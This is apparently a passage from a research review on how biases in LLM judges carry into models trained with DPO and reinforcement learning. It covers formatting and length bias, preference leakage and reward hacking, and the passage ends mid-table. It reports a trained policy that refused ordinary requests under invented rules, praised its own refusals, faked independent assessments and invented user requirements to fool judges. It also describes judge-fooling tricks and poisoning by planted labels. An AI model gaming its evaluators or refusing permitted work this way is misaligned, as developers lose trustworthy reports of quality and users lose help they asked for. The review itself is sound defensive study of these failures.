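After DPO on pairs in which the winning answer had three headers and the losing answer had two, the model turned nearly every word into a header, although no training answer had more than three. DPO trained the model to use more headers, and nothing in the data set an upper limit. Training it to imitate the same winning answers instead slightly reduced the number of headers, because the model already used more than three.

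A real judge would prefer the extra header only some of the time, say on 60% of otherwise equal pairs. At the DPO optimum, the model's odds of writing three headers rather than two would then be multiplied by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), which is about 58 when β is 0.1. Early stopping keeps real training well short of this optimum.

Very few biased labels are enough to bias a reward model if nothing in the data contradicts them. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every pair with bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in formatting, and always marked the formatted answer as the winner. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version of an answer to the plain one.

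| Share of planted pairs | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The planted pairs made up less than 1% of the data, but they were the only evidence about formatting. A reward model could fit them without getting any other pair wrong. In ordinary data, some formatted answers lose, which should make a bias harder to plant.

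The researchers then used the reward models to label answers for further training. DPO made Llama-3-8B-Instruct use more bold text and lists, even when the labels came from the reward model trained without planted pairs. In a second experiment, they compared offline DPO on 60,000 prompts with online DPO, which sampled new answers in three rounds of 20,000 prompts. One online round produced about as much formatting as the whole offline run, and later rounds added more. PPO also produced more formatting than offline DPO.

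Online training compounds the bias, because once the policy starts using more bold text, the biased reward model picks winners from new answers that already contain more of it. Adding bold text is also much easier than improving an argument, so the policy learns to do it sooner.

Length grows in a similar way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that training with DPO or reinforcement learning makes answers longer, and that reinforcement learning can greatly amplify a slight length preference in the data. UltraFeedback has a modest length preference. Its winning answers average 198 words and its losing ones 175, according to Zhang and colleagues. On AlpacaEval, the answers GPT-4 prefers average 325 words, against 239 for those it rejects. Part of these gaps is legitimate, since a more complete answer is often longer, but training can't separate that part from the judge's bias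 toward length.

There is less direct evidence that a judge's bias towards agreeing with the user reaches the trained model. Human preferences favour answers that match a user's beliefs, so a judge that imitates people well can acquire the same bias. DPO made Olmo 3 abandon correct answers more often when users objected, but most of that increase came from pairs labelled by model size instead of by a judge.

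### Traits that pass through labels alone

A judge can also pass on a preference unrelated to the answers it compares. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) instructed one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the judge, to love a particular animal. Another copy, the student, wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The researchers scored each sequence by how much the animal instruction raised the probability the judge assigned to it, compared with a neutral instruction. The highest-scoring sequence became the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser.

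When the judge had a preference for cats, DPO on its preference labels raised the student's measured preference for cats by 5.5 points over a control model. Reversing the labels lowered it by 7.9 points. Supervised fine-tuning on the winners raised it by only 0.9 points. The student had written all the sequences itself and none mentioned an animal, so the preference could only have come from the judge's choice of winners.

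The method is quite different from asking a judge for a verdict. The team subtracted the neutral judge's scores, leaving only the effect of the instruction. They ran only preliminary tests with judges that write their verdicts, so the result doesn't show that ordinary verdicts carry such traits.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained two small models with GRPO to write lists of invented words or numbers. The reward was the likelihood of each list under a judge, with the neutral part left in. They paired each run with another whose judge preferred a different animal, and compared the two students to measure the effect of the judge's preference. In 17 of 46 usable settings, the student moved measurably towards its own judge's animal. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the judges.

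The hidden signal was fairly mundane. With invented words, judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and with numbers, they favoured larger or smaller ones depending on the animal. The effects were also small, as a typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7% and often did not change the student's answers.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student, because the judge favoured lists that didn't move the student in the right direction. In further tests with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the student's answers did pick up those traits. For now, hidden traits look like a much smaller risk than visible biases such as length and formatting, although they are harder to find by reading the data.

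### When the judge also marks the test

A biased judge can give a model higher scores after training has made its answers worse. In the example with the length bonus, if the long answer's true quality is 0 and the short one's is 0.2, training lowers the model's average quality from 0.10 to 0.01, because the model now gives the long answer 95% of the time. The judge's average score rises from 0.35 to 0.49. A developer who tests the model with the same judge, as Arena Learning did for its Elo ratings, would see only the rise in score.

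The test judge doesn't have to be the same model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge favours models trained on data from itself or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the fine-tuned models against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

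Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$. The preference leakage score for models $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

Each term compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average from both judges. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge's student 40%, the score is 20%. A score of zero means neither judge favours its own student on balance.

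| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If two students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means that each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins, which turns a tie into a clear victory. The near-zero scores in the last row may mean that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged each other's students fairly, or that they had similar preferences. The score measures how far two judges diverge, so it misses any bias they share.

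The team used GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students to test other relationships between the teacher and the judge.

| Relationship | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

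The second and third rows are the most troubling for developers. One model was trained on the judge's answers, another was trained on that model's answers, and nearly all of the bias remained. Many open models have been trained on other models' answers without a full record of where those answers came from, so a developer may not know that a judge and a model are related.

All of these students had learned from complete answers. When the teachers supplied only the labels for DPO, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%, which means that one of two equally good students would get about 53% of the wins. The lower score is closer to what we should expect when training on verdicts, although the experiment used a single round of DPO and didn't test reinforcement learning. With number sequences, however, DPO transferred more than fine-tuning did, because the student had written all the text and only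 the labels carried the signal.

The judges did not seem to recognise their students. When asked to identify them, they did about as well as guessing or worse, while a small classifier could pick out a student's teacher from three candidates 82% of the time. Much of the bias came from style. Having another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic traits lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes lowered it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%.

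Using an unrelated judge for the final test avoids this kind of leakage, but it doesn't remove biases that most judges share. If a model learned from Gemini's verdicts to write in markdown, Claude would probably rate its answers highly too.

### Correcting the judge

Telling a judge to ignore a bias does very little. When Hou and colleagues added an instruction not to favour longer answers, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same. Li and colleagues used human-labelled pairs to measure GPT-4's bias towards models trained on GPT outputs. They calculated how often it wrongly preferred these models' answers, minus how often it wrongly rejected them. The difference was 17.8 points without any correction, 18.3 with a warning in the prompt and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

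Length control corrects the test scores, but not the verdicts that trained the model. The version used on AlpacaEval fits a statistical model of how the verdicts depend on the difference in length, then estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. To correct for length bias in training, developers can balance the lengths of winners and losers or train a reward model to separate length from quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which both methods weakened the link between reward and length, but made the reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

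Correcting for one bias can also push the policy towards another. If the judge rewards both length and agreement with the user, a policy that no longer gains from length can still gain from agreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies agreement and expressed confidence as the features most likely to replace length when a developer suppresses it.

Zhang's team separated formatting from quality with a reward model that scores each separately. Training pushes the formatting score to correlate with the amount of bold text or lists and the quality score to be unrelated to it, while the sum of the two has to predict the winner. The developer then uses only the quality score. The table compares this method with deleting every pair that contained the formatting, which removed 57% of the data. The last two columns show accuracy on two parts of RewardBench, a test for reward models.

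| Reward model | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Difficult chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 89.0% | 92.5% | 71.4% | 83.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 64.4% | 75.5% |
| Two scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 72.8% | 82.9% |

Both corrections nearly removed the preference for formatting, but only the two-score model kept its accuracy. That model needs a program to count the unwanted feature, which is easy for bold text but much harder for flattery.

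Zhou and colleagues trained judges on examples of the biases. GPT-4o wrote incorrect answers that had a tempting feature, and the judge earned a reward for rejecting them. The share of Qwen2.5-7B's correct verdicts that a bias could reverse fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without those examples lowered it only to 20.7%. Accuracy on unmodified pairs hardly changed.

These judges may have overcorrected. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the rewritten ones, in which the worse answer had the tempting feature. A judge that ignored the feature should do about equally well on both. In training, the answers written to display a feature were always wrong, so the judge could have learned to penalise the feature. The higher score could also be because some of the rewritten pairs were easier. If the judge overcorrected, a policy trained on its verdicts would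 learn to avoid length or confidence even where they help.

### Calibration across groups of answers

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives the longer answer an 80% chance of winning on a certain kind of pair, but people choose that answer only 65% of the time. Calibration lowers the 80% to 65%. An adjustment based on overall averages can miss this overconfidence if the judge is underconfident about short answers, because the two errors offset each other in the average.

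*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that looks for such errors in many groups of pairs at once. It uses human labels to learn where the judge is consistently wrong, based on the judge's confidence and a numerical representation of how the two answers differ. The developer doesn't have to name the biases in advance. Across the datasets, the median calibration error fell by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best reductions from other methods were 36%, 22% and 31%.

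Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Giving the method information about which answers were longer reduced the remaining length error by about another third. But the method works best with tens of thousands of human labels, and many developers use a judge to avoid collecting those. It also moves the judge's verdicts towards those of the people who supplied the labels, so any biases they have remain. The experiments measured only the judge, and the effect on a model trained with the corrected verdicts is unknown.

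### Why a panel can repeat the same mistake

If several judges make independent mistakes, a majority vote cancels many of them. If the judges share a bias, the vote strengthens its effect by reducing the random variation that sometimes lets the better answer win. In the earlier example, a single judge picked the longer, worse answer 57% of the time. If five judges have the same length bonus and otherwise err independently, the majority picks that answer 64% of the time. With twenty-five judges, the figure rises to 77%.

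Averaging scores has the same limit. The average score is true quality plus the judges' average bias plus noise, and adding judges reduces only the noise. Panels therefore help when biases point in different directions. Claude Sonnet 4's mild preference for short answers would offset part of Llama 3.3's preference for long ones. The story-feedback system used a majority vote to reduce family bias, which makes sense because each judge favours a different family. But a panel of the five judges Soumik tested would still favour markdown.

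*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate quality from judges' shared biases statistically, without human labels. The method assumes that each judge's scores depend on true quality and on hidden factors, such as length, that influence several judges at once. It estimates these factors from the pattern of agreement among the judges and weights the scores so that they track quality. The researchers tested two versions with panels of 11 to 20 small open models.

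The average error on UltraFeedback scores was 0.85 with a majority vote, 0.69 with a simple average and 0.62 with CARE. Adding emojis or decorative formatting to answers changed the panel's scores by 0.92 points with a majority vote, 0.51 with an average and 0.38 with CARE. The results on preference pairs were less consistent. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, the better version of CARE raised accuracy from 52% with a majority vote to 58%. On another dataset, made from Reddit users' preferences, one version raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while the other lowered it to 54%.

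It is hard to tell which hidden factor is quality. By default, CARE picks the one that explains most of the agreement among the judges. If the judges agree mainly because they all favor long, well-formatted answers, the method could treat that preference as quality and reinforce it. To guard against this, the team suggests using a small set of answers rated by people.

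## When the trained model learns to exploit the judge

A developer can measure the judge's length bias before training because ordinary answers vary in length. Other errors in the judge go unnoticed because the answers that expose them are very rare, but training can still lead the model to produce those answers.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers is empty self-praise, which the judge scores 1 point above everything else. A test set of 1,000 pairs would probably contain no such answer, so this error wouldn't lower the judge's measured accuracy. But if training reaches the KL-penalised optimum with β = 0.1, the extra point multiplies an answer's probability by about 22,000 before rescaling, and self-praise would make up 69% of the trained model's answers. This is reward hacking, in which the judge's score rises but the answers get no better.

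### Which weakness training finds first

Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied the rates at which these two things happen to predict which trick a policy would learn first. Their judges compared answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer, and some judges accepted a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as correct.

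Suppose trick A appears in 2% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, while trick B appears in 1% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. In a training step with 256 answers, the judge rewards A about 3.1 times and B about 2.3 times. A should therefore spread first, although B is more likely to fool the judge when it appears.

The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO in 36 main runs. In most of them, they first planted the tricks in the model's fine-tuning data. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and the trick with the highest product of the two rates came first in all 12. The trick the judge accepted most often came first in only 6, so testing the judge alone would have given the wrong prediction in the other 6.

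Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When the policy rarely finds the right answer, an answer that tricks the judge may be the only one rewarded in a group of eight, which gives it an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of only about 0.5.

When no tricks were planted, the model didn't exploit the judge within 300 steps. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model contained any of the tricks. Longer training gives a model more chances to produce a rare trick, so 300 steps without exploitation don't show that a judge is safe.

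### The score rises while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton first measured this pattern carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth, used its preferences to train smaller reward models, and trained policies on the smaller models' scores. As training continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose and then fell.

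With reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

$d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, $a$ sets the early gains, and $b$ determines how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.4, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 20, and by about 148 the policy is no better than when it started. Policies reached higher gold scores when the reward model was larger or trained on more data.

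Random errors alone would not normally cause this fall. If the small model's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a rise in the score would always bring some rise in quality. If the noise had half the variance of quality, two-thirds of each gain in score would be a gain in true quality. The observed fall requires a different kind of error, such as inflated scores for answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

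Every label in the experiment matched the gold model's preference, so the small models' mistakes came from imperfect learning. A developer who trains a reward model on a perfect judge's verdicts would still face this problem.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but performance still rises and then falls in a similar way. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, and used GPT-4 to compare these with human-written ones. With a weak KL constraint, performance peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The same formula fitted the win rates well. The smallest model declined soonest, and correcting for length didn't prevent the decline. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which a model ranked stored pairs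 reliably indicated how good its answers were.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far the amount of preference data allows a policy to improve. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log M\}}$$

Going from 20,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 13%. Each time the data doubles, a developer should let the policy move only slightly further from its starting point, because moving beyond that mostly exploits the reward model's errors. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It also held with randomly noisy labels, but the analysis didn't cover a judge with consistent biases.

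### Training against copies of a gold judge

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, applied the gold-judge method to judges that are themselves language models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores.

Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained further with a reward for accurate scores. The team used the judges to train three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge then scored the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

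All the judges that didn't reason led to severe reward hacking. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed this fall and allowed a higher peak gold score, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent the fall. Every run with that judge still ended in reward hacking when the team added KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Giving the judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold judge, didn't prevent reward hacking either.

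The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold judge (100 is perfect, 0 is chance) and what happened to the policies.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, brief reasoning (43 tokens) | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
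| 8B, medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below full reasoning |
| 4B, full reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, full reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 4B judge with full reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly less often than the 14B judge did, but policies trained with it earned far higher gold scores. Policies trained with a 1.7B reasoning judge got worse, though less severely than those trained with the 1.7B judge without reasoning. Policies made only small gains when the judge was an ordinary Qwen3-4B that reasoned but had no training from the gold judge.

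The researchers read the answers as well as the scores, which on their own could have suggested that reasoning judges solve the problem. The model described earlier, which refused ordinary requests under invented rules and praised its own refusal, was the Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge. It also added text that imitated the end of its answer, so that the praise looked like an independent assessment. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected.

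The gold judge's instructions already included marking down answers written to manipulate the score. The team rewrote the instructions to target this particular strategy, but the strategy still worked on the gold judge.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers to different prompts with a baseline model's answers. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two policies didn't do as well there, so how well the deception worked depended on the model being trained as well as the judge.

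### The same failure with pairwise judges

The team also trained two 8B judges to pick the better of two answers. On held-out pairs, the judge without reasoning matched the gold judge's choice 90.0% of the time and the reasoning judge 94.8%. The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B with each judge, using win rates as the reward.

The two judges differed by less than 5 points in accuracy, but training with them produced very different policies. Training with the judge without reasoning led to severe reward hacking, which was evident in the gold judge's evaluations. The policy trained with the reasoning judge did well against GPT-4o in the gold judge's comparisons and nearly matched OpenAI's o3 on Arena-Hard.

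| Model | Creative writing (%) | Hard prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring judge with reasoning | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

These scores include Arena-Hard's correction for style. Without it, the pairwise model scored 99.2% and 97.2%.

The trained model had again learned to mislead judges. Besides false endings and self-praise, its answers included requirements that the user had never set and that the answers met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real. The trick suits pairwise judging particularly well, because the other answer can meet invented requirements only by luck.

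### When the gold judge is wrong too

The gold-judge method detects reward hacking from the gap between two scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), like the earlier analysis of panels, treats a judge's score as quality plus bias plus noise. To see what the gap can miss, we can split the bias into a part that the gold judge shares and a part it doesn't:

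$$s_{\text{train}} = q + B_{\text{shared}} + B_{\text{own}}, \qquad s_{\text{gold}} = q + B_{\text{shared}}$$

Apart from noise and errors unique to the gold judge, the gap between the training and gold scores is $B_{\text{own}}$, the part of the training judge's error that the gold judge doesn't share. If the policy exploits this part, only the training score rises. Exploiting errors that both judges share raises both scores, just as better answers would.

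The two kinds of judge probably gave such different results because a judge that imitates another's reasoning is likely to go wrong at the same steps, so outputs that fool one often fool the other. Policies trained with judges that learned to reason without imitating the gold judge fooled only the training judge. GPT-4.1 used a different prompt and method, but it isn't a fully independent check on gpt-oss-120b because both models come from OpenAI.

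A falling gold score is therefore better evidence than a rising one. A fall shows that the training judge has become unreliable, or at least that the two judges now disagree. A rise shows that the answers have improved only if checks against human judgments, tests or answer keys rule out a weakness that both judges share.

### Stopping before the decline

If quality peaks and then falls, a developer can try to stop training at the peak. In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

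The peak is hard to find without true labels. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with a judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the answers.

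Every 25 steps, the team measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three outside judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

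The weak judge's own score peaked at or near the end of training, so it couldn't be used to detect the exploitation. A measure that needs no outside judge worked better. The researchers had the policy write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the policy was to produce those answers without the criteria. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' score. The method needs written criteria, so it doesn't transfer directly to a pairwise judge that has only general instructions.

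### Judges and criteria kept out of training

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a simple monitoring routine in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the policy's answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 steps. The warning sign is that the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall. *Rubric Dropout* argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't produce this pattern, because it shifts all of that judge's scores by the same amount. That is true of a constant error, but a preference for long answers has a growing effect if the policy's answers get longer, so the developer still needs to look at what changed.

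The outside judge should come from a different model family than the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical consultations raised the score for covering required content by 5 points but lowered the score for appropriateness by 28, to less than half the untrained model's score. A judge from the training judge's family detected a smaller loss than a judge from outside it did.

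The outside judge may also need different instructions. When comparing the medical answers without any list of criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in nearly all of them. In dialogue and writing, both preferred the trained model, so the training did not always do harm. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar conflict even with their strong judge. Judges using the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and a better judge can't fix criteria that reward the wrong things.

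### Making the judge harder to fool

Better judges seem to limit the damage. Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.69 between a judge's ability to separate right from wrong answers and how deeply the policy exploited it. The results don't clearly show what determines when the hacking starts.

A developer can also require the judge to quote evidence. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge gave high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct, until a revised prompt made it quote supporting text for each criterion about content. Claims alone then no longer earned credit. Other loopholes may remain, however. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick with a rule, the policy learned a different one in all four runs.

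Google DeepMind tested a more general defence in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In ordinary training, the judge read only the solution. In debate training, a second copy of the model being trained wrote a critique arguing that the solution was wrong, and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers measured accuracy with an answer key, but did not use the key in the reward for either version.

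| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key as the reward | 77.3% |

With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge got worse at recognising correct solutions. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This stability matters more than the 2-point gain, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. Some of it may come from slower training, since the version with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and spent half of each batch on critiques.

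The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without word limits, critiques grew long and the critic won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they also left the critic less room to explain a real error. The researchers designed the experiment to study reward hacking, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in commercial training, even though they used a model close to those Google deploys.

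Developers can also train the judge or reward model on answers designed to fool it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained this way produced policies that a language-model judge preferred and that stayed closer to the starting model. The most heavily trained reward model predicted ordinary preferences less well than the original but produced a better policy. To automate the search for weaknesses, Beigi, Jin and colleagues trained one model to exploit a reward model and another to spot the exploits from the reward model's internal activations (*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, 2026).

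Updating the judge during training, as D2PO does, keeps its training data current with the policy's answers. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that updating the policy and the judge together can lead to a less visible form of reward hacking. It concludes that the updates still need human preference data from outside the training loop, because a model that supplies all its own rewards often fails to become a reliable judge.

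### Human spot checks

Reading a few dozen answers can reveal an exploit that two judges miss. If 5% of a policy's answers use the exploit, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The Llama model in the Meta and Yale experiment used its false refusals so consistently that ten answers would have been enough to reveal the pattern.

Subtler failures take more careful reading to catch. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, the answer met only part of a criterion that required several things. A hurried reader, or one without medical training, could easily make the same mistake as the judge.

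People should also check answers that were not used to adjust the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge's prompt until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects, but it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. The system's optimiser rewrote prompts instead of training a model, but a judge tuned on a small sample can mislead a developer in either case.

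Checks early in training aren't enough. In the Meta and Yale runs with reasoning judges, gold scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before rising sharply, probably because the policies didn't find a strategy that worked until then. A sudden jump in the score is therefore a good reason to stop and read the answers.

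## Whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

A judge that makes fewer mistakes should train a better model. The experiments with flipped labels support this, because they changed only the error rate, and higher error rates generally did more harm. But real judges also differ in which pairs they get wrong and in how far apart they score good and bad answers, and accuracy doesn't measure either difference.

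### Experiments that swap the judge

The cleanest test is to have several judges label the same answers, then train one model on each set of labels. *Tulu 3* (2024) ran this test with 10,000 prompts and found that the trained models were about equally good, with the one trained on GPT-4o's labels slightly ahead. Similarly, training on GPT-4o's labels for the Qwen pairs worked no better overall than training on labels based on model size. Many pairs in both experiments probably had a clear winner that any competent judge would have found.

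The judge's accuracy matters more when the answers come from the model in training and are either right or wrong. In *Libra* (2025), two reasoning models of 7 and 8 billion parameters each wrote four solutions to every mathematics problem. Seven judges marked the solutions right or wrong without an answer key, and the models then trained with DPO on pairs of one solution marked right and one marked wrong. More accurate judges consistently produced better models. The best judge, which was 82% accurate, raised the 7B model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 39.2% to 43.3%. Judges that didn't reason at length were less accurate and helped less.

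Better labels also seem to matter more when there is less training data. When Mukherjee and Sitaram trained their 3B model on 256 or 512 RewardBench 2 pairs, using labels from their activation-reading classifier instead of the judge's verdicts raised its accuracy by 2.9 points. With all 1,387 pairs, the gain was 1.1 points in one run and zero in another.

The gains in reinforcement learning are similarly real but modest. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained two small Qwen models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using either Qwen2.5-3B or the more capable gpt-oss-20b as the judge. Training with gpt-oss-20b gave the higher test score in 15 of 16 comparisons, but the average gain was only about 1.5 points out of 100. The final grader, gpt-oss-120b, belongs to the same family as gpt-oss-20b, which may have raised the scores of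 the models trained with that judge.

Larger reward models have given mixed results. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that enlarging reward models from 13 to 70 billion parameters, or adding training data, made them more accurate but improved the policies surprisingly little. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), PPO raised a model's average over five tests from 50.7 to 52.3 with a 9B reward model and to 53.5 with a 32B one. But on AlignBench, a test of open-ended answers in Chinese, the policy trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better. A judge's general ability isn't decisive either. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025), labels from a 32B model trained specifically to judge produced a better model on AlignBench than GPT-4o's labels did.

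### What judge benchmarks predict

A judge's benchmark score is a good guide to how well it will do if it only has to pick the best of several finished answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports a test in which 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers. Their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

The same benchmark predicted PPO results much less well. The researchers trained one starting model, which averaged 54.1 over nine tasks, with 17 different reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But decent and good reward models, with scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all produced policies about as good as the one DPO produced from the same preference data, which reached 60.3. Some top-scoring reward models barely helped, and these had either started from a different base model than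 the policy or been trained on different kinds of prompts.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast between two judges that reason before giving a verdict. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored within one point of each other on three benchmarks, and the team used each to train Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

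When RRM-32B picked the right answer on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, its explanation missed the real reason 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, when a user says their presentation went badly, a judge might correctly prefer the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. This does no harm on an ordinary pair, but in reinforcement learning the policy can learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

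The team then trained new judges, rewarding some for correct verdicts alone and others only when both the verdict and the explanation were right. The table shows the judges' HelpSteer3 results and the average score over eight benchmarks of the policies trained with them. Before training, the policy averaged 53.9.

| Judge | Correct verdicts (%) | Correct, with a sound reason (%) | Trained policy |
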